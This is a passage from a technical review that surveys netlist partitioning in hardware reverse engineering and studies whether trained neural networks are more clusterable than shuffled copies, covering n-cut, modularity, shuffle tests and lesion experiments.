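Their study looks for words rather than larger modules. It groups signals whose fan-in (the tree of gates that feeds a signal) has a similar structure, regardless of how densely the signals connect to each other. This method suits the 32-bit example, where no data wire joins one bit of the register to another but every bit has the same small tree of gates behind it.

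REWIND and REBUS, two of the three methods tested, score the similarity of two signals from 0 to 1 by comparing their fan-in trees level by level, down to a chosen depth. REWIND picks an ungrouped signal at random, groups it with every other ungrouped signal whose similarity to it is above a threshold, and repeats. REBUS starts from input words that the analyst already knows. It follows pairs of signals from a known word to the signals they feed, and puts those in the same word if they are similar enough.

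REPCA describes each signal by a list of numbers, such as the size of its fan-in at several depths, its gate type and its distance from the nearest flip-flop. It compresses the list to three values with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most, and then groups signals with similar values. The baseline was an older approach that groups flip-flops by the control signals they share.

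The table gives each method's average NMI on four circuits: an AES encryption core, two small processors (the 16-bit MSP430 and the 8-bit 8051), and an RSA encryption core. Each average is over a range of thresholds or other settings. Where the result depended on the depth of the fan-in trees, the table gives the lowest and highest averages.

| Circuit | Flip-flop pins | True words | Shared control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Grouping nothing |
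|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 8051 | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| RSA | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The last column is calculated from the entropies that Meade and colleagues list for the true words and from the number of flip-flop pins, and does not appear in their study. The calculation assumes that the entropies use natural logarithms. This is almost certainly right, because with base 2 a typical flip-flop in the 16-bit MSP430 would belong to a word of about 37 bits.

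Meade and colleagues conclude that REBUS was the most consistent method and had the highest average NMI. But on the three larger circuits, its scores are within 0.02 of the baseline, which is the score for grouping nothing. These scores are therefore no evidence that REBUS recovered words in those circuits, though they don't prove that it grouped nothing, because correct and incorrect merges can cancel out in the NMI. The other methods' averages on the same circuits are below the baseline. The small RSA core is the only circuit where any method clearly beats the baseline. There, grouping by shared control signals scores 0.90 and REWIND scores up to 0.78.

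Averages may understate what the methods can do with good settings. At some thresholds, for example, REWIND scored higher than REBUS on both processors. But an analyst with an unknown netlist doesn't have the correct words to use in choosing settings. REPCA needs an estimate of the number of words, and its score fell when the estimate was too low. Meade and colleagues tried estimates between 4 and 200, so every estimate was too low for the AES core, which has 405 words.

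The methods also differ greatly in speed. On the AES core, REWIND took 146 seconds for fan-in trees two gates deep and 4,578 seconds for trees five gates deep. REBUS never took more than 20 seconds, and the baseline took less than one second. Meade and colleagues write that the results show more accurate methods are needed.

Another approach looks for known functions rather than density or similarity. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) searches a netlist for small groups of gates that compute a familiar one-bit function, such as the carry of an adder. It then joins these groups into larger components if they share a select signal or pass a carry from one to the next. In a floating-point unit, this method found 140 multiplexers, 59 decoders and 37 adders or subtractors.

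Together, the algorithms covered between 45% and 93% of the gates in eight netlists. On a large system-on-chip with more than 375,000 combinational elements, they covered 68% of the gates that remained after simplification. The inferred components can overlap, so a final step chooses a non-overlapping set.

These figures are shares of gates covered, and Meade and colleagues object that they don't show how much of the coverage was correct. The method also concentrates on the datapath, the part of a chip that stores and computes on words. Its regular structure makes it the easiest part to recognise, and in processors it contains most of the gates. Still, a component that passes a functional test computes the function it is labelled with. Clustering by wiring alone doesn't guarantee this.

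### Placement as a further cue

An analyst who photographs a chip or decodes a bitstream also learns where each cell sits. Layout programs put related cells near each other to keep wires short and signals fast, so position may help show which cells belong together. Position is not fully independent evidence, because the programs place cells partly according to their connections.

Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues tested the idea on FPGA circuits with 153 to 3,607 cells. They first grouped all cells at the same site of the chip, then merged groups that were close together and whose small subgraphs had similar structure. They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other.

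The average NMI was 0.74 with position and 0.48 without it. Using position only for the first step gave scores from 0.23 to 0.63, which rose with stricter similarity requirements for the subgraphs. The groups may have become more accurate, but stricter requirements also produce smaller groups, and NMI penalizes small groups only lightly.

The best thresholds came from trying several combinations on the same thirteen circuits, so the result on a new circuit may be somewhat lower than 0.74. The other reported combinations averaged between 0.56 and 0.71. Even so, the gap between 0.74 and 0.48 suggests that position carries information that the wiring does not show as clearly.

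The paper on DANA, a tool that groups flip-flops into registers, argued that positions are useful in custom chips but unreliable in FPGAs, where a register has to go wherever the chip has free resources. The experiment suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for designs of a few thousand cells.

### Why recovery fails

*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus et al., 2024) is the best account of a real case. It describes reverse-engineering an FPGA in the iPhone 7 without source code. The chip, which Apple calls Maggie, controls the vibration that imitates a home button press. Its netlist had 5,046 gates, including 3,241 look-up tables and 1,342 flip-flops, which is tiny by modern standards.

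Several of the problems Klix and colleagues had came from the synthesis program. Besides merging logic across module boundaries, it can copy a gate or a whole subcircuit so that each copy drives fewer gates. Two copies of one control signal look like separate signals, which can lead a clustering algorithm to put the bits of a single register in different clusters. They removed 353 duplicates from Maggie, but if two modules compute the same value independently, merging their gates creates a link that the designer never drew.

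FPGAs make merging worse because one look-up table can absorb several gates. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues note that this can nearly erase the structure of the original logic. Klix and colleagues recovered some of this structure by breaking look-up tables into simpler parts, which uncovered 1,619 multiplexers.

Changing the synthesis settings can break a method. Meade and colleagues describe how WordRev, a tool that spreads known words through a netlist, recovered only four bits of each six-bit word under one optimisation setting. Tests on unoptimised netlists are therefore hard to trust. Karadağ and colleagues point out that one neural-network method was tested on netlists without any merging across module boundaries, although such merging is one of the main obstacles in real chips.

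Errors in the netlist are another problem. In Maggie's netlist, 36 nets had no source or no destination, probably because the public description of the bitstream format was incomplete. Klix and colleagues repaired them by hand, but only after they understood the surrounding circuitry, so a partitioning algorithm would have had to run on the faulty version.

Netlists from photographed chips are likely to have more errors, since dust, uneven polishing and closely spaced wires cause mistakes in the image software's output. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all netlist algorithms assume an error-free input.

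Feedback caused the most trouble. Searching for finite state machines through strongly connected components works only if each machine forms a small loop of its own. Maggie had 55 such components. All but seven consisted of three gates or fewer, and a single one contained more than 5,000 gates. (Klix and colleagues counted them in a netlist whose look-up tables they had already broken up, so this number isn't comparable with the original 5,046.)

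A component this large doesn't show where one state machine ends and the next begins. The state machines were so interwoven that Klix and colleagues often couldn't separate them even by hand.

A giant component can contain clusters, because a densely wired group can lie inside a larger loop. For example, the two triangles joined by one edge would form a single strongly connected component if signals could travel both ways along every edge, but n-cut would still separate them. The interwoven state machines are a problem for any partitioning method, because partitioning depends on narrow interfaces and an expert could find none in these machines. Klix and colleagues nevertheless recovered Maggie's algorithm by combining automated methods for the regular parts of the circuit with manual analysis of its control logic.

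### The state of the field

Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, 77 of them about analysing netlists. They conclude that netlist research has concentrated on the early steps, such as partitioning and identifying modules, and that the steps rarely fit together. Some methods for identifying modules assume a perfect partition. Many others, including Werner and colleagues' clustering, depend on thresholds set by hand.

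The review also tested how much of the published work others can repeat. The reviewers found 30 sets of published code, images or data and could still get 25 of them, one only in part. For 18 papers, they had working tools and results they could test. They reproduced the key results of seven, or 4% of all 187 papers.

They spent at least six hours on each set before giving up and did not ask the original authors for help. Most attempts failed because of missing netlists, labelled data or evaluation programs. A failed attempt therefore shows only that outsiders can't check a result, not that the result was wrong.

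Klix and colleagues' study is one of the seven. The 30 include none of the studies that cluster gates by wiring alone, and none of the studies by Meade and colleagues, Subramanyan and colleagues or Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues. The creators of one neural network that partitions netlists with the help of placement data published their code, but the reviewers could not reproduce the network's key results. So the figure of over 90% for OpenSPARC T1 and the other designs, for example, rests on the original authors' tests.

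Secrecy explains part of this. Of the papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% published code or data, as did 7% of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest. Export rules and licences also make researchers reluctant to share chip images and netlists. Sharing is slowly becoming more common. Of the papers from 2021 to 2025, 24% published code or data, compared with 9% of earlier papers.

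Karadağ and colleagues recommend public test sets that pair each netlist with its source code, its module hierarchy and a label for every gate. They also want researchers to synthesise the same designs with different optimisation settings and to add realistic errors to the netlists.

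## Whether trained networks are more clustered than chance

Since a trained network has no source code to check a partition against, researchers usually ask whether it divides more cleanly than a random network of the same kind. Filan and colleagues found that most of their perceptrons divided more cleanly but most of their small convolutional networks did not, and the differences were usually modest.

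### High scores on random graphs

*Q* subtracts the share of edges that would fall inside the groups if the edges were placed at random. But a search picks the best of a graph's many possible divisions, and that one can score well by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how high *Q* can get this way for random graphs.

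One of their examples is a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. It has about 400 edges, so each node has about four. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group. But such a graph typically has some division into seven equal groups with about 36 edges inside each. That division keeps 252 of the 400 edges inside groups, a share of 0.63. The expected share is 1/7, so *Q* is about 0.49. This is well within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong group structure, even though the graph's edges were placed without regard to groups.

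For a random graph with *n* nodes and edge probability *p*, Guimerà and colleagues approximate the highest *Q* as

$$Q_{\max} \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pn}\right)^{2/3}$$

where *pn* is the average number of edges per node. The formula gives 0.54 for the example, slightly more than the direct calculation. Sparse graphs score highest: with 10,000 nodes and two edges per node, it gives 0.98. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends the calculation to random graphs whose nodes have very different degrees. The highest *Q* of such graphs falls on a single curve when one measures it in units of the average square root of the degree divided by the average degree. If all nodes have the same degree *d*, this unit is 1/√*d*, so here too denser graphs score lower.

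N-cut has the same weakness. Even in untrained perceptrons, the search finds partitions with n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, below the 11 expected at random.

### The shuffle test

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is not enough to solve this problem. Training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. It makes some weights much heavier than others, and a search can exploit any unevenness, even if the heavy weights are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with copies that contain the same weights in a different order:

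1. Build the weight graph of the trained network, divide it into 12 clusters by spectral clustering, and record the n-cut.
2. Make a copy in which the weights of each layer are in random order. For a convolutional network, shuffle the edge weights between channels, which amounts to giving each grid of weights to a random pair of channels.
3. Cluster the copy in the same way and record its n-cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 copies, or 100 for networks trained on ImageNet.

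Each copy has the same layers, the same number of zeros and the same set of weights as the original. If the original has a lower n-cut than its copies, the arrangement of its weights must be the reason.

The *p*-value is the probability of doing at least this well if the trained network were just another shuffle. If *r* of the *n* copies score as well as the original or better, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

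Even when the original network is more clustered than every copy, *p* can't go below 1/51 (about 0.02) with 50 copies or 1/101 (about 0.01) with 100 copies, however large the difference in clustering.

A *p*-value of 0.02 for one network is not strong evidence, but Filan and colleagues usually trained five networks in each setting. If trained networks were no different from their shuffled copies, the chance that all five would be more clustered than all of their copies would be about 1 in 345 million. The chance that at least one would be is 9%, so a result of "1 out of 5" is very weak evidence that trained networks are more clustered.

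The test is limited because a gap between a trained network and its shuffled copies may come partly from differences in strength between neurons. In a trained network, some neurons have many heavy edges and others have almost none. Shuffling evens this out, because each neuron in a layer gets a random sample of the layer's weights. The random model behind *Q*, by contrast, keeps every node's degree. Rescaling a neuron could also create some of these differences without changing the network's function.

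An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles, which should allow *p*-values as low as 1/321, or 0.003. However, every *p*-value in its tables of individual networks equals 1/321 plus a multiple of 10/321 (0.003, 0.034, 0.065 and so on). This pattern would appear if the program had made 32 different shuffles and counted each one ten times. In that case, the lowest possible *p*-value would be 1/33, or 0.03, and the results would be less precise than 320 shuffles should give. The later experiments with 50 and 100 shuffles don't show this pattern.

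### Perceptrons

The table shows the results for perceptrons that recognise MNIST digits. Each row averages five networks. The last column divides the n-cuts by 12, which gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster.

| Training | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Weight leaving a cluster, trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
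| No regularisation | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 | 84% / 85% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 83% / 86% |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 76% / 54% |
| L2 | 9.639 | 9.387 | 1 of 5 | 80% / 78% |
| Pruned, no regularisation | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 | 74% / 77% |
| Pruned, dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 | 70% / 77% |
| Pruned, L1 | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 | 84% / 23% |
| Pruned, L2 | 8.335 | 8.599 | 3 of 5 | 69% / 72% |

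Every network trained without L1 or L2 regularisation had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, both before and after pruning. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The pruned networks trained with dropout on that dataset had an average n-cut of 8.110, compared with 9.131 for their shuffles.

Among the common training methods, dropout had the largest effect, making networks easier to divide. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that one might expect the opposite, because dropout encourages a neuron to rely on many neurons in the previous layer instead of a few that might be switched off. Neither version of the study explains the result.

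The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 12 clusters. Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment on pruned networks using 4, 7 and 10 clusters, training ten networks with dropout and ten without for each dataset. In every combination, at least seven of the ten networks were more clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

The result depends more on the dataset. The 2020 version also reports on perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which were shrunk and converted to grey. With 4 clusters and no dropout, only one of the ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. Before pruning, all ten had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles. With dropout, nine of the ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

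The 2021 paper leaves these networks out and concludes that perceptrons trained on image classification without L1 or L2 are reliably more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. The CIFAR-10 networks are an exception. They classified only about 42% of new pictures correctly, but that is not a good reason to dismiss them, because the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate.

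### Convolutional networks

The results were very different for the small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels. On MNIST, without regularisation or pruning, its n-cut was 10.687 and the average for its shuffles was 10.673. None of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. With dropout, the difference was about as small. On Fashion-MNIST, one network in five had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles without dropout, and two in five did with it.

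Pruning made these networks less clustered than chance. The unregularised MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 10.462 after pruning, while their shuffles averaged 10.034. Across both datasets and all four kinds of regularisation, none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and in every setting the trained networks had a higher average n-cut than the shuffles.

The one clear exception was L2 regularisation without pruning. All ten of those networks had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles, averaging 8.050 against 10.252 on MNIST and 9.303 against 10.578 on Fashion-MNIST. But an average of about 8.05 could mean either that 67% of the weight leaves each of the 12 clusters, or that three tiny clusters are almost disconnected while 89% of the weight leaves each of the other nine. In the second case, most of the network would be about as hard to divide as before.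 The advantage disappeared when Filan and colleagues pruned the networks.

Filan and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning. The average n-cut was then 6.341, against 7.977 for the shuffles, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. This is one of the larger gaps in the study, with 53% of the weight leaving the average cluster instead of 66%. When L2 regularisation was added, the averages were 6.135 and 7.994, and four of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard practice for these networks but pruning is not.

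Finally, they tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with one copy of each design.

| Network | N-cut | Mean n-cut of 100 shuffles | *p* | Weight leaving a cluster, trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.01 | 65% / 68% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.01 | 61% / 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.01 | 66% / 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.01 | 53% / 53% |
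| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.01 | 34% / 35% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.02 | 24% / 24% |

Five of the six networks were more clustered than all 100 shuffles. For the sixth, Inception-V3, one shuffle was at least as clustered. The table includes only one network of each design, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

### Statistical significance and size

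The ImageNet networks show that a low *p*-value can accompany a small effect. The n-cuts of ResNet-50's shuffles have a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so a gap of 0.06 is dozens of standard deviations and almost certainly not due to chance. But the gap means that 34.4% of the average cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster instead of 34.9%, which is a negligible difference for someone who wants to study the clusters one at a time.

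ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have low n-cuts mostly because of their architecture, since their shuffled versions have nearly the same n-cuts. A deep network is easy to divide into blocks of consecutive layers. Suppose 48 identical layers are connected in a chain, with the same weight between every pair of neighbouring layers. Dividing them into 12 blocks of four layers gives an n-cut of 2.8, with only 23% of the weight leaving the average block, even though the neurons within each layer are interchangeable. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's low n-cut to its modular architecture, which its designers chose before training.

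The effect is larger in the pruned perceptrons trained with dropout, where 70% of the weight leaves the average cluster instead of 77%. In Béna and Goodman's networks, about 85% of the connections stayed within the two halves at *Q* = 0.35, and the halves still showed little or no specialisation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to keep weight inside two groups than twelve. But the perceptrons are far from having the narrow interfaces that an engineer would expect between modules. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

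### Cases where the shuffles divide better

L1 regularisation produces the strangest results. Pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with it had an average n-cut of 10.063, compared with 2.72 for their shuffles. For pruned VGG networks trained with it on CIFAR-10, the averages were 4.701 and 0.741.

A likely reason is that L1 training leaves a few heavy weights among many that are close to zero. In the trained network, the heavy weights have to form paths from the input to the output, so they tend to share neurons. Shuffling scatters them, and many end up between neurons that have hardly any other edges. These neurons form small groups that are almost disconnected from the rest of the network, so the shuffled networks have a very low n-cut.

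If this explanation is right, the comparison is not very informative for L1 networks. The shuffles get low n-cuts for the same reason as the lopsided divisions that Filan and colleagues rejected in some L2 networks, and a trained network with real groups could still have a higher n-cut than its shuffles. The VGG networks trained without regularisation may have the same problem, since their n-cut was 8.189 and their shuffles' was 3.819.

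Filan and colleagues rejected some L2 networks and retrained them until the n-cut was well above zero, so the L2 rows for perceptrons describe selected networks rather than the full range that L2 training produces.

With only two clusters, the effect disappears. None of the 40 pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and for MNIST without dropout the n-cuts were 0.333 for the trained networks and 0.330 for the shuffles. The layers probably explain this. If the average weight were the same everywhere in the perceptron, cutting it between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.337, close to the measured values. The search may be making this cut, and shuffling weights within layers hardly changes its n-cut. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor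 comparable to the number of neurons.

### Whether sparsity explains the clustering

Pruning explains part of the clustering in trained networks, since a network with fewer edges to cut is easier to divide. The untrained perceptrons had an n-cut of about 10.3, and training with pruning but no regularisation lowered it to 8.88. Shuffled versions of the pruned networks, which are equally sparse, had an n-cut of 9.18. So about four-fifths of the fall comes from having fewer and more uneven weights, and one-fifth from where the weights are. With dropout, each accounts for about half.

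A sparse graph can still be hard to divide, though. Expander graphs have few edges per node, but any division into two large parts cuts a substantial share of those edges. These graphs don't have the layers of a neural network, so they show only that sparsity and clustering are different properties. Better evidence that sparsity alone doesn't explain the clustering is that the trained perceptrons were more clustered than shuffled versions with the same number of zero weights.

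The clustering might also depend only on which connections pruning removes, and not on the sizes of the remaining weights. To test this, both versions of the study used a second shuffle that rearranges only the non-zero weights and leaves every zero in place. The table shows the results from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used 4 clusters and ten pruned perceptrons per row. The averages for the second shuffle are calculated from the paper's figures for individual networks.

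| Dataset and training | Trained n-cut | Ordinary shuffles | Shuffles that keep the zeros in place | Networks that beat all shuffles of the second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no dropout | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no dropout | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.73 | 2.01 | 1.79 | 7 of 10 |

With dropout, the positions of the zeros account for about two-thirds of the gap between trained networks and ordinary shuffles on MNIST, and about three-quarters on Fashion-MNIST. The sizes of the remaining weights account for the rest. Without dropout, the pattern is less clear. On MNIST, the pruned topology is slightly harder to divide than a random one, so the trained networks are more clusterable because of how their weight sizes are arranged. On Fashion-MNIST, no network was more clusterable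 than all the shuffles with the same topology.

Using a few representative networks, Filan and colleagues report that trained networks were always more clusterable than their topology would predict, and that shuffles that kept the topology were always more clusterable than those that did not. The individual figures support this summary well for networks trained with dropout, but only partly for the others.

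### Learning and memorising

Clustering could also be a by-product of the training algorithm, whatever the network learns. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels from 0 to 9. The networks couldn't learn the labels and stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about the same as those of untrained networks. After pruning, the average n-cut without dropout was 9.336, against 9.326 for the shuffles, and none of the 20 networks (ten with dropout and ten without) had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

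They then made the task easier by using only 3,000 noise images and training for longer. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The average n-cut was 8.746 for the networks and 9.154 for their shuffles, a slightly larger gap than for networks that had learned to read digits (8.880 against 9.183). With dropout, the networks reached only 21% accuracy on average, and six of the ten had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

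So the clustering seems to come from fitting the data and not from the training algorithm alone. But random labels on random noise have no natural sub-tasks, such as finding a curve or processing one side of a picture. If a network that memorises noise is as clustered as one that classifies digits, then clustering above chance does not show that a network has divided its task into sensible parts.

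### Tasks with separate parts

If clusters reflect separate computations, tasks with separate parts should produce more clustering. Filan and colleagues tested this with their images of two MNIST digits side by side, comparing networks that had to add two independently chosen digits with networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it.

On MNIST, the results fit the prediction. The pruned networks that added two digits had an average n-cut of 8.460, against 9.181 for their shuffles, while those that received the same digit twice had 8.923 against 9.036. All five networks in the first group had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, as did three of the five in the second group.

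The results for clothing pictures were weaker. The gap between networks and shuffles was 0.41 for the sum task and 0.35 for the task with two pictures of the same class. The sum-task networks also had a higher n-cut (8.637 against 8.447), so they were harder to divide in absolute terms. These experiments report only n-cuts, so they don't show whether any cluster corresponds to the left or right picture.

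For the small convolutional network, they put the two pictures in separate input channels, because convolution and pooling treat different positions in an image alike. Networks given two different pictures were somewhat more clusterable than networks given two pictures of the same class. But only a minority were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, and after pruning none were.

A regression task gave a stronger effect. The network received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to compute 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as *x*, *xy*² and *x*²*y*². Every term except the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so it makes sense to compute each term once and reuse it. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.009, against 9.301 for the shuffles, so on average 67% of a cluster's weight was on connections to other clusters, compared with 78% in the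 shuffles. Even the pruned networks trained with L1 had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles on this task, with 6.665 against 8.468. The effect of L1 therefore depends on the task as well as on the penalty.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters specialise in different kinds of input, by training networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines labelled with the number of lines. If one part of the network handled digits and another handled lines, the n-cut should be lower for the mixture than for either dataset alone. It was 7.955 for the mixture, between 7.361 for lines and 8.880 for digits. When the digits and lines had separate labels, the mixture's n-cut was 8.26.

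The 2020 version tested more mixtures of datasets, with inconsistent results. With 4 clusters and no dropout, networks trained on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 had an n-cut of 1.822, lower than networks trained on MNIST (2.000) or CIFAR-10 (2.06) alone. When the two datasets had separate labels, the n-cut fell to 1.587. Combinations with the line pictures mostly fell in between. The study draws no conclusion from these results. It compares raw n-cuts across datasets without comparing each network with its shuffles, so differences in the distribution of weights could explain some of the differences in n-cut.

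### Modularity measured on the weights

Several other groups have measured *Q* instead of n-cut. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary community detection doesn't suit layered networks, because it looks for groups with many internal edges, and neurons in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Their method groups neurons within a layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after it. They found a correlation between *Q* and a network's error on new data. Filan and colleagues point out that this work doesn't show that trained networks are more modular than untrained networks or networks with the same weights shuffled.

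In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) had similar trouble with the Louvain method on small networks that control an agent in a grid world. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each input feeds many neurons, and edges run only between adjacent layers, so Louvain returned clusters that covered too few layers and split modules into pieces. Their version clusters the network without the inputs, then assigns each input to the cluster it connects to most strongly. It also merges neighbouring clusters if this makes the clusters better separated and a closer match to groups of neurons that respond alike. They trained these networks with a penalty that encourages modules, so the results don't show how clustered an ordinary network would be.

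Evidence from recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, is mixed. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), networks trained without a special penalty had a weight *Q* of −0.005 for groups that the researchers had chosen in advance, about what random wiring would give. Choosing the groups in advance avoids the inflation that comes from searching for the best partition, but it can miss other groups. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), directed *Q* rose during training in recurrent networks with an L1 penalty, and rose further in networks that also had a penalty on long connections.

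*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that a graph with positive modularity appears in the weights of an unconventional language model during training. Positive modularity alone is weak evidence that a network is more clustered than chance, since random graphs can have it too. An increase during training could come from changes in the sizes of the weights or in their arrangement.

Some studies calculate *Q* on graphs of neurons' behaviour instead of their weights, which addresses a different question. In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) selected the most active neurons for each class of image and joined pairs that were often unusually active together. They found that *Q* was closely related to accuracy on the training data. However, their method adds edges between neurons selected for the same class, so it partly builds these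 groups into the graph. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also calculates *Q* from the similarity between neurons, and notes that *Q* relies on a particular model of a random graph.

None of these studies repeats the shuffle test on ordinary perceptrons or image networks. No machine-learning preprint up to 2026 seems to independently replicate or rebut it, so the evidence that standard training produces more clustering than chance comes almost entirely from one research group.

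## Whether the clusters do separate jobs

Even a network that has only memorised noise can be clustered, so to learn what a cluster does, researchers have to compare the network's behaviour with and without it. Hod and colleagues did this for six image classifiers, from a perceptron trained on MNIST to large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

### Lesions and artificial images

Hod and colleagues call a group of neurons important if removing it greatly reduces the network's performance, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input.

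A cluster often spans several layers, and different layers represent an image in different ways. Hod and colleagues therefore split each cluster by layer into subclusters and tested them one at a time. They compared each subcluster with 19 randomly chosen groups of neurons, each the same size as the subcluster and from the same layer. The sizes had to match because removing 50 neurons usually does more damage than removing five. The researchers left out subclusters that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer.

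To measure importance, they lesioned each subcluster by setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then recorded how far the network's accuracy on test images fell. To measure coherence, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until it excites the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. The visualisation score is the total size of the neurons' responses to the final image. If one image can strongly excite a whole group of neurons, they probably detect related things.

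They also tested whether subclusters serve particular classes. If a lesion lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on pictures of 4s, by one point on pictures of 7s, and by amounts in between on the other digits, the range of the drops is 19 points. A large range suggests that the neurons matter mainly for some classes. The other class test measured the entropy of the network's output on the artificial image. Entropy is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one label.

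### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Hod and colleagues summarise each set of comparisons in two ways. For the Fisher statistic, they rank each subcluster among its 19 random groups. It can finish in any of 20 places, which they turn into percentiles from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. The statistic for *n* subclusters with percentiles *pᵢ* is

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

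*F* averages 0.98 if every place is equally likely, and would be 3.69 if every subcluster came first. When the subclusters are no different from random groups, 2*nF* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a *p*-value. For the smaller networks, Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each design and combined the *p*-values. After correcting for the number of tests, they counted a result as significant if its *p*-value was at most 0.025.

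The effect measure uses the size of the differences instead of the ranks:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

Here *xᵢ* is a subcluster's measurement, such as the accuracy lost in a lesion, and *μᵢ* is the average for its random groups. The measure runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference.

The two summaries can disagree. Suppose a network has ten subclusters, and removing a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing any one of four subclusters lowers it by 6 points, more than any random group does, and removing any one of the other six lowers it by 0.2 points, less than any random group does. *F* is then 1.49, well above chance, because each of the four adds 3.69 to the sum and each of the six still adds 0.03. But *E* is 0.71, because most of the subclusters matter much less than random neurons. Hod and colleagues count this pattern as a positive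 result because the partition has found some groups that matter unusually much, but it does not support any claim about the typical cluster.

### Results for importance

The table shows the results when Hod and colleagues clustered each network as a whole. An asterisk marks a Fisher statistic that is not significant. They did not report lesions for VGG-19 or visualisation scores for ResNet-18.

| Network | Graph | Lesion, *F* | Lesion, *E* | Visualisation, *F* | Visualisation, *E* |
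|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| | Correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10* | 1.00 |
| | Correlations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09* | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| | Correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
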